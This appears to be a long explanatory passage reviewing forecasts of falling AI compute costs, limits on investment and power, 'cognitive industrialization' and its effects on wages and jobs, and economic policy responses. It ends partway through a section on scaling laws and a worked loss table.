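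Genewein and colleagues separately estimate that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and note that the record doesn't yet cover a full decade. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes a study that ran about a million queries through various models and found that accuracy per watt had improved by a factor of 5.3 in two years, or 2.3 a year, due to better chips as well as better models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster, by a factor of about 13 a year, but prices also respond to competition.

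Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* is the closest match to the essay's claim. It combines chip sales with an index of inference performance. Raw compute grew 2.6 times over the same year, so capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as raw compute. At 4.6 times a year, capacity would grow about a hundredfold in three years, whereas the essay projects a thousandfold increase by 2030. Smaller models that can do the work of today's larger ones would probably add to this growth, but they would have to add another factor of ten to match the essay's projection.

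The essay's multiple also doesn't determine how many agents there would be, because that depends on the starting number. A thousandfold increase would turn two million agents into two billion, and a larger starting number into far more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion could soon exist at the upper bound, if they all run on cheap models.

The projection also assumes that the new compute is used to run agents like today's. Companies may prefer to use it for training, research or larger models that need more compute per agent. Training and inference now receive comparable amounts of compute, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, so moving all training compute to inference would only roughly double the number of agents, a one-time gain.

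### Whether the money will last

Investment is the factor least able to keep growing at its current rate for ten years. Growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies spending about 9,500-fold in a decade. Anthropic's compute bill is now close to $40 billion a year. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, in less than nine years. Effective compute therefore can't grow ten billionfold in the way the calculation describes. Either hardware and algorithms would have to improve faster than before, or growth in effective compute must slow.

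Three more years of this growth would require spending to rise about 16-fold, which is a lot but not impossible on its face. Epoch AI expects that, if trends continue, the computing clusters that train the most advanced models will cost over $100 billion by 2030 and support training runs of about 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4 used. Its researchers think developers could pay for this if revenues keep growing at recent rates, and they argue that AI could be worth trillions of dollars if it made people more productive in a significant share of work tasks. They treat continued growth to 2030 as a strong baseline, but concede that developers might stop investing if scaling became too expensive. Google DeepMind commissioned the analysis, though the conclusions are the researchers' own.

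The cloud companies are already close to the limit of what they can pay from their own business. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that in June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Past that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so a loss of investor confidence could end the growth in spending before a fall in demand for AI does.

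### Power, chips and the price of compute

Data centre construction has kept pace so far. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest one known, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

Epoch AI thinks electricity is unlikely to limit training before 2028, and that any shortage after that looks solvable. Companies can build solar plants with batteries or burn gas on site without waiting for a grid connection, and they already spread some training runs over several data centres. This reasoning applies to a single training run, which needs gigawatts. The essay's argument about huge numbers of agents concerns all the world's AI chips together, which already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

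OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about 4 times a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so its compute per watt grew about 1.3 times a year. By a rough calculation, if all AI compute grew 3.75 times a year with the same improvement in efficiency, demand for power would grow 2.8 times a year, from 20 gigawatts to about 440 gigawatts in three years. That is not far below the average electricity use of the United States. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, the rate for new chips, demand would reach about 130 gigawatts. Supplying 130 gigawatts would require a very large building programme, and supplying 440 by 2030 is hard to imagine without a much bigger gain in efficiency.

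Local politics can also slow construction. New York state imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres in July 2026, as Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reported. One state's ban may only move construction elsewhere, but the newsletter also reports JPMorgan's warning of a wider backlash.

Memory speed and the connections between chips can also limit how much a data centre gets done. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast it calculates. Operators get round this by serving many users with each read, but that takes more memory to hold the users' conversations. In large training runs, the connections can be the limit, because thousands of chips must exchange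 their corrections before the next step. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory and connections may therefore be much less than twice as useful. But Bogaart and colleagues point out that inference performance can also improve much more than raw speed suggests, which is why Epoch AI built the index that Li used.

Shortages could also make compute more expensive. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Clark points to an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems would create so much demand for it. The hardware factor is based on the assumption that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year. A tenfold rise in price would cancel almost six years of that improvement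 for anyone who has to buy or rent chips, even if the chips kept getting faster.

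## The billion-dollar AI task that would cost a thousand dollars in ten years

Genewein turns the growth in compute into a forecast about cost. As 凤凰网 reports, the essay says that an AI task needing about $1 billion of compute today might need only $1,000 in ten years, if hardware and software keep improving at recent rates. The longer report gives the working. Genewein and colleagues assume that the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold every year:

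cost after n years = $1 billion / 4ⁿ

- After six years, the cost is $1 billion / 4,096, or about $244,000.
- After eight years, it is $1 billion / 65,536, or about $15,000.
- After ten years, it is $1 billion / 1,048,576, or about $950.

The fourfold rate is the product of two of the three growth factors, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, rounded down from 4.5. Without the rounding, the task would cost about $290 after ten years.

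The forecast leaves out growth in investment, because adding chips lets more tasks run without making any of them cheaper. Suppose a task takes one chip an hour, at $2 an hour. If the owner of 1,000 chips buys 1,500 more of the same kind, they can run 2.5 times as many tasks an hour, but each still costs $2. If instead each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation and a better model needs only a third as much of it, the cost falls to 44 cents. A halt in investment would therefore weaken this forecast less than the essay's forecast of agent numbers, but it would still weaken it somewhat, since part of the algorithmic gain appears only when developers scale up.

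### How researchers measured the fall in prices

The factor of 3 for algorithms refers to inference here and comes from a study of what customers pay. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark, so a model with a low price per token still counts as expensive if it reasons at great length. Then they estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and accuracy, since cost-conscious customers would choose among those.

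The table gives the yearly fall in price as a factor, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | no estimate |

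Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software figure comes from only 13 prices and is compatible with no fall. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Roodman and Emberson, at Epoch AI, found a faster fall over a longer period. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, from 2023 onward, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this average down into 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI's o3 model could reach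 in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

The cost in that example fell unusually fast, about 80-fold a year, partly because the level was new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Costs can also fall in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) points out that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little from 2025 until a sharp drop in mid-2026.

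In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues think Epoch's estimates were higher than theirs partly because newer models often need more tokens to answer the same question, which per-token prices don't reflect.

### Price and the cost of compute

A price can fall because computation gets cheaper or because the seller accepts less profit. Suppose an answer costs a company 1 cent in compute and the company charges 3 cents. A year later the compute costs half a cent, and a rival has forced the price down to 0.6 cents. Customers see a fivefold fall, though the cost has only halved. The company now has little margin left to give up, so the price can fall only about as fast as the cost.

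More efficient serving also lowers prices, for example when operators process more users' requests together and leave their chips idle less often. These savings are limited, since a chip that does useful work 40% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as productive this way.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate technical progress from changes in profit. Anyone with suitable chips can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Open-weight prices fell by factors of 4.6 and 4.7 a year on the two benchmarks with enough data. Dividing by about 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a little over 3, the factor the report uses.

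The report's figure for compute cost is an estimate from prices, so the uncertainty in those prices carries over to it. Across the 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the billion-dollar task would cost anywhere from 14 cents to $385,000 after ten years. The estimate also depends on following only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, before any adjustment for hardware.

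On the mathematics benchmark, the factor by which prices fell each year was 2.5 times larger for all models than for open-weight models, which the researchers attribute to competition. Competition can't keep adding this much to the decline for long, because ten years of it would require a starting price about 9,000 times the cost.

Falling prices may also overstate technical progress because of subsidies. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss with their investors' money, so part of the price drop is a subsidy. But prices can understate progress when a company with no close rival keeps its savings as profit, or when large customers negotiate discounts that published prices leave out.

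### Slower estimates

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI like those that statistical offices use for computers. The index combines 21,024 published prices with a capability score that Zhu estimated from 64 benchmarks to track the price per token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7. Companies barely changed the prices of models already on sale. The decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as older ones. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

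The gap between 1.7 and 13 has several causes. Zhu's index gives every model on sale equal weight, even overpriced ones, while Roodman and Emberson follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and 21-fold when the most-used models counted for more. Zhu also measures the price of tokens rather than the cost of finished tasks. The data on finished tasks showed no clear decline in cost, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier, too few to test the thirteenfold figure.

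Zhu's work also suggests that all the price studies may overstate how fast the price of real ability has fallen, because cheap new models may have seen the test questions in training. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed a pattern consistent with such leaks. Removing these six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but under one method it cut the yearly fall in price from a factor of 2.4 to 1.5.

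Better algorithms may also reduce the cost of a fixed task by less than the factor of 3 implies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares four estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The estimate from image recognition is about 2.5 times a year, while Gundlach's separate work on training gives only about 1.09 times once the gains that depend on scale are removed. At the lower rate, with hardware improving 1.5 times a year, the billion-dollar task would still cost about $7 million after ten years.

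CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to estimate that the price of a given level of ability fell about thirtyfold in a year.

### The ten-year sum at other rates

| Yearly fall in cost | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
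| 2 times | $31 million | $3.9 million | $980,000 |
| 4 times | $980,000 | $15,000 | $950 |
| 13 times | $2,700 | $1.23 | less than 1 cent |

The twofold rate is a reasonable slow case. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on how capable a model had to be to count. A twofold yearly fall for ten years cuts the cost a thousandfold, as does a fourfold yearly fall that stops after five. That is enough to support the report's more cautious statement that much of what today's AI can do would become cheap even if the trends lasted only five more years. To reach $1,000, the cost would have to fall fourfold every year for the whole decade.

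The thirteenfold row is the least realistic because 13 is an average across performance levels of different ages, while the example follows a single level as it gets older. If the annual price drop for the billion-dollar task slowed evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the first two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's findings, and then stayed at 4.7-fold, the task would cost about $12 after ten years. It would cost more if the slowdown continued.

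### Why AI bills can rise all the same

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task uses 20 times as many, its cost doubles. Agents use a lot of tokens because they reread files and earlier results at each step. According to the cloud company DoiT, Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that token use could differ by up to 30 times between repeated runs.

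Current models also use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a test in which agents control a robot at a simulated laboratory bench, GPT-6 Astra processed about 20 million input tokens per run and the Chinese model Kimi K3 about 100 million. At least 95% of this input was text the model had already processed in earlier steps, for which sellers usually charge much less. Output varied more, from 31,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra to 523,000 for Qwen3.8-Max. A buyer who compared only prices per token could easily pick the model that costs more for the whole task.

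Customers also keep moving to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but much less of the progress on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

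Comparisons from 2026 show that the best model can cost less than weaker ones. In *EmbedGym*, published that November, AI agents wrote and repaired firmware, the software built into devices, and tested it on simulated hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest pass rate, 98.2%, at 3.2 cents a task, while some weaker models cost three to six times as much. At 3.2 cents each, $1 billion would pay for about 31 billion such tasks.

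*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gives a more typical picture. Across 690 office tasks, the cost per task differed about a hundredfold between models. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed the most tasks, 97.7%, compared with a best score of 31.3% in early 2023. The cheapest capable agent was an open-weight Chinese model. A cheap model may save a firm a great deal of money if occasional errors don't cost it much.

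In cyber-defence, an example from the report, today's standard won't remain good enough. Suppose a bank protects its software with a model that finds 95% of the flaws that today's best attackers can find. In five years the same protection may cost a thousandth as much, but attackers will have better models and find flaws that the old one misses. The bank therefore has to buy newer models, and may have to run them more often, because cheaper AI lets attackers attempt more attacks. Litigation and financial trading could work the same way, since success there depends on being better than the other side.

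### Which tasks the sum covers

The calculation applies to work that AI can already do and for which today's quality will still be good enough in ten years. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could spend a few dollars to launch an AI run like the one that moved Bun, a 500,000-line program, to another programming language in under two weeks. The result of such a job keeps its value when better models appear, as does a translated archive or a search of a million old contracts for one clause.

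The saving matters most for tasks whose compute is expensive now. After ten years at the fourfold rate, a $100,000 search for a proof would cost about 10 cents, so a mathematician who can't afford it today could run it. A firmware task that costs 3.2 cents would fall to a few millionths of a cent, but its owner would hardly notice the difference.

The calculation doesn't cover tasks that no AI can yet do at any price, because they have no starting cost to divide. When a future model first does such a task, the cost may be high and may depend on how much the model has to reason.

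It also covers only the compute in a project. A $1 billion drug programme might spend $900 million on AI and $100 million on laboratory work and clinical trials. After ten years at the fourfold rate, the AI would cost about $860, but the laboratory work and trials would still cost $100 million. The whole programme would be ten times cheaper rather than a million times, and further cuts in the cost of AI would save almost nothing.

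## Cognitive industrialization: what cheap AI work would do to the economy

With "cognitive industrialization", Genewein compares the effect of these falling costs to what happened when machines replaced handwork. The longer report gives the steps, and cotton yarn can illustrate them:

- The cost falls. Spinning machines let one worker make as much yarn as many hand spinners. An AI model does something similar for, say, translating the letters an insurer receives.
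- The product becomes standard. Mills sold yarn in numbered grades, so a weaver knew what would arrive. A standard for translation might allow one serious error in 10,000 letters.
- Suppliers become interchangeable. A weaver could buy the same grade from another mill if the first raised its price, and the insurer could switch to another company's model.
- Supply grows. Cheap and reliable yarn made it worthwhile to build large weaving sheds. The insurer might translate its whole archive and reorganise its offices around the result.

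Genewein and colleagues think standardization and interchangeable suppliers are "highly likely" once AI work is cheap and widely available. Mental work, or at least the part that today's AI can do, would then be a commodity that buyers choose mainly on price.

The comparison is weakest at the second step. A weaver can test yarn by weighing it and pulling on it, but it may take a lawyer to judge a legal opinion. A company also has to open its records to an AI supplier and settle who pays for mistakes, so switching suppliers is harder than reordering yarn. Industrialization should therefore come first where work is easy to check, as with software that has to pass automatic tests.

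### Why better models aren't necessary

The report's claim is meant to hold even if no future model is more capable than today's best, because it only requires today's abilities to get cheaper. In one of its examples, many AI agents propose new uses for existing medicines and rank each other's ideas. If the price of such a search fell a thousandfold, a small charity could run one for a single rare disease, even with models no more capable than today's.

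A halt in progress might even help standardization, because companies have little reason to design a process around a model that its supplier will replace in six months.

There are exceptions, such as cyber-defence, where buyers need the best model available. The claim is about supply, and Genewein and colleagues say the effect on the economy and jobs depends on further assumptions. They also say that tasks which still need people would become bottlenecks.

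### What happens when 90% of the work is free

Suppose an insurance claim takes an employee ten hours. Nine are spent reading documents, calculating and writing letters, and one is spent inspecting the damage and agreeing on a settlement. In a 40-hour week, the employee handles four claims. If AI took over the nine hours at no cost, the employee could handle 40 claims, ten times as many. Improving the AI's share of the work further could not raise that number.

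In general, output per worker rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI helps with and s is the factor by which it cuts the time people spend on that share.

| Share of the work | Time cut tenfold | Time cut a thousandfold | Time cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI has cut the time for 90% of the work a thousandfold, cutting it to zero raises output per worker by only 1%. Extending AI to 99% of the work multiplies output per worker by about nine. Genewein and colleagues expect bottlenecks to increase the pressure for more automation. In the example, that pressure comes from the hour of inspection, which now holds up ten times as many claims as before. But automating that hour may require better models. Without them, industrialization can go ahead but raise output per worker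 only to a fairly low limit.

The effect on jobs depends on demand. With the same number of claims, the insurer would need 10% of its staff. If cheaper insurance tripled the number of claims, it would need 30%.

### Skill and coordination

Another limit appears when many agents have to work together. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg argued that thresholds in coordination, not just skill, determine when AI transforms the economy. Alex Imas is Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics. The mathematics is in a working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

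Imas and colleagues start from the fact that companies, rather than individuals, compete in markets. They distinguish competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their main example, output per worker is:

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

- m is the number of workers in the firm, human or AI.
- L is the firm's competence. It is an average of the members' coding and writing skills that gives most weight to whichever is weaker.
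- The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in small firms and then levels off.
- c is the members' average coordination. If c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because meetings, handovers and conflicting aims take up more effort. If c is above 1, it grows.

Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c is coordination. The best size is 6 members when c is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. When c is above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive. Raising competence makes a firm of any size more productive but doesn't change the best size.

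### An economy of fourteen people

In the example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse scores, and two coordinators score 1 at both but work very well with others. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It lets a team of people beat an AI that is better than any of them individually.

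AI then enters at a fixed rental price per copy. The table shows how wages change. Anyone can earn 0.25 by staying out of these firms.

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI at the average level of the fourteen people working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at both tasks, with the same coordination as before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, everyone still has a job, but coders and writers earn 30% less. They had earned extra because the supply of people with their skills was limited. Once anyone can rent more copies of the AI, the price of the product falls by about a third, to AI firms' production cost, and wages fall with it. In the third row, the coordinators overtake the specialists because they can make teams of highly skilled AI agents more productive.

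If the AI's coordination instead rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any large enough market. Coders and writers keep their jobs in a niche market, but some coordinators become unemployed because the AI no longer needs them. Imas and colleagues suggest that the economy has changed little so far because AI is skilled but still coordinates badly.

### How much depends on the threshold

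The authors present these results as scenarios, not forecasts, and call the formula a little "ad hoc". Two calculations suggest that the threshold at 1 may matter less than their essay implies.

Raising coordination slightly above the threshold of 1 adds little output per copy. At 1.05, a firm of a million copies produces only about twice as much per copy as the best firm with coordination just below 1. At 1.5, it would produce about a thousand times as much. A giant firm would therefore need an AI well above the threshold or an enormous market. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking everything.

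People can also lose their jobs well before AI reaches the threshold. One variant assumes that people can earn 1 elsewhere, holds the AI's skills at 4, below the human teams' 5, and raises the AI's coordination from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. The best AI firm at that point has only about eleven copies. The switch depends on relative cost, so a rise in human wages or a fall in the price of compute could trigger the same job losses.

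Displacement can also be gradual. If coordination stays fixed at 0.96 while AI skills rise from 3, a firm that already mixes people and AI steadily cuts its specialists from 4.58 to zero.

Some evidence supports the mosaic idea. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the work, describes a test of 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics. A person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The first result is surprising, since psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If abilities are more strongly correlated in the working population than in this test, human teams have less of an advantage over copies of one model.

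### Whether speed and numbers could be enough for superintelligence

If AGI became cheap enough, someone could run millions of copies at high speed, and the result might count as a weak form of ASI. Genewein and colleagues think cheap compute could help produce abilities beyond those of any current model or group of agents, because it allows larger groups and longer reasoning. But they think it is impossible to say definitively how fast abilities would grow with compute.

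Measurements of today's agent teams suggest that output would grow much more slowly than the number of agents. According to 新智元, a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a thousand times as many agents would do only 28 to 110 times as much work. Imas and colleagues also cite early experiments in which adding agents produced about half as much gain as letting a single agent reason for longer, so extra speed may be worth more than extra copies.

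This limit applies to agents working together on one problem. A thousand agents translating a thousand separate letters don't need to coordinate. Cheap AGI could therefore do huge amounts of ordinary work, which is what cognitive industrialization requires, and still fall far short of ASI, because the threshold for ASI concerns work on a single problem. Better coordination among agents could close this gap.

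### What the economy of 2026 shows

The first step of cognitive industrialization has largely happened, since AI work is cheap and widely sold. The effects on the wider economy are still small.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. If every daily user saved one hour in eight, the total saving would be 2% of all working hours, and some of that time might not go into more work.

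Similarly, 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. AI may still have saved companies money. When all competitors cut their costs, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices, as happened with many industrial goods.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying rise in share prices. Most of the spending goes on imports. These gains come from spending on AI, whereas cognitive industrialization would have to raise productivity at the firms that use AI. Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

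Call centres are a better test than the economy as a whole, because much of their work is already standardized and companies often buy it from outside suppliers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that alone doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But in the Philippines, the industry association reported about 60,000 additional workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times* article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

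A 5% decline is much smaller than the 90% reduction in the insurance example. Either AI still handles a modest share of the work, or cheaper service has increased demand.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it changes employment or the structure of markets, as in the fourteen-person economy, so an important effect could be missing from total employment figures. 新智元 gives early figures that partly support this. In occupations exposed to AI, junior employment fell by 7.7% to 19% and starting pay by 4.2%, while jobs and pay for senior staff held steady or rose. AI start-ups employed 25% fewer people than comparable firms. But because junior employment has already fallen, the order of effects may be less clear than in the model.

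### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor explain the small effects without a coordination threshold. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" without meaning that it is unimportant.

Their main point is that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it are separate processes. AI laboratories can speed up the first, but the other two depend on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. For example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained their workers.

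Narayanan and Kapoor add that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine, because users want to see a system work safely in real conditions first. They also think benchmarks exaggerate practical usefulness. A model can pass a law exam, but most of a lawyer's job is unlike an exam. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect people to spend more of their time telling it what to do and supervising its work.

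In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended this view to machine learning researchers in July 2026. He considers it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

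In the report's introduction, Genewein and colleagues accept that this could be right and don't try to refute the argument about slow adoption. They write that AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. They argue that cognitive industrialization remains highly plausible even if the estimates are off by some orders of magnitude. This supports the prediction of a cheap supply of AI work, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept, but it doesn't show that companies will reorganise quickly enough to use it.

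Imas and colleagues give a stronger reply. Earlier machines had to operate within human firms, so they had their effects only once those firms changed. AI agents might instead form new firms and compete with the old ones. An insurer that never learns to use AI could then lose its customers to one made up almost entirely of AI agents. Such a firm would still need a licence, capital and someone to hold responsible for its mistakes, so adoption would depend partly on whether governments allow it.

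The 2026 data fit the normal-technology view well, but they don't rule out a sudden change later. In the variant with the jump at 0.85, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI firms become cheaper, so employment would be steady before a sudden change too. A better test is whether AI-only firms start to win customers and whether pay falls in occupations where AI matches people.

### Policies for falling wages

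Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, ask four questions about each of their eleven policies:

- Does it give people more agency and democratic power?
- Does it protect their welfare and make them more resilient?
- Could a government realistically introduce it?
- Would it still work if AI developed differently from what the government expected?

A research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures in labour policy, welfare and taxation. It tests them against scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with no need for human labour, and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, with support for selected industries.

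A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. If the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $20,000 receives $2,000 and has $22,000 in total. If their wage falls by 30%, as it does for the specialists in the second row of the wage table, they earn $14,000, receive $5,000 and have $19,000. The $3,000 increase in the payment covers half of their lost earnings. Unemployment insurance would normally pay nothing, because the person still has a job.

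Such a tax is also useful when the forecast is uncertain, since it costs little while wages hold up and expands automatically if they fall. But it would be difficult to fund. In the example, the government pays $3,000 more just as it collects less tax on wages, so in the more extreme scenarios it would have to raise much of the money by taxing profits, wealth or consumption.

An automated system of several AI agents produced the assessment in the research paper. The rankings therefore depend on how well those agents judge policies that no country has tried under such conditions, and they are weaker evidence than a trial with real households.

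## First path: larger models and more data

The first of Genewein's four paths, "Scaling models and data", continues the approach that produced today's AI. Genewein and colleagues note in the longer report that it is the only path for which researchers can fit forecasts to past data. Those forecasts use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

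### Scaling laws

Performance here means the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

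Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Ten doublings, which make the model about a thousand times larger, reduce the loss by 41%.

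Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times as many parameters on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedule. Developers shrink the adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

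Hoffmann's team tested their rule against DeepMind's Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Using the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher. It also needed about a quarter as much compute per token to run.

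### A worked example of diminishing returns

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula with two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

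Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in one of the original graphs. The old constants fitted these runs badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The new fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2085 and β = 0.3658, which brings the best ratio back to about 20.

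The table applies the new constants to four models with 20 tokens per parameter. The avoidable loss is the part above E.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | 0.713 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 0.314 |
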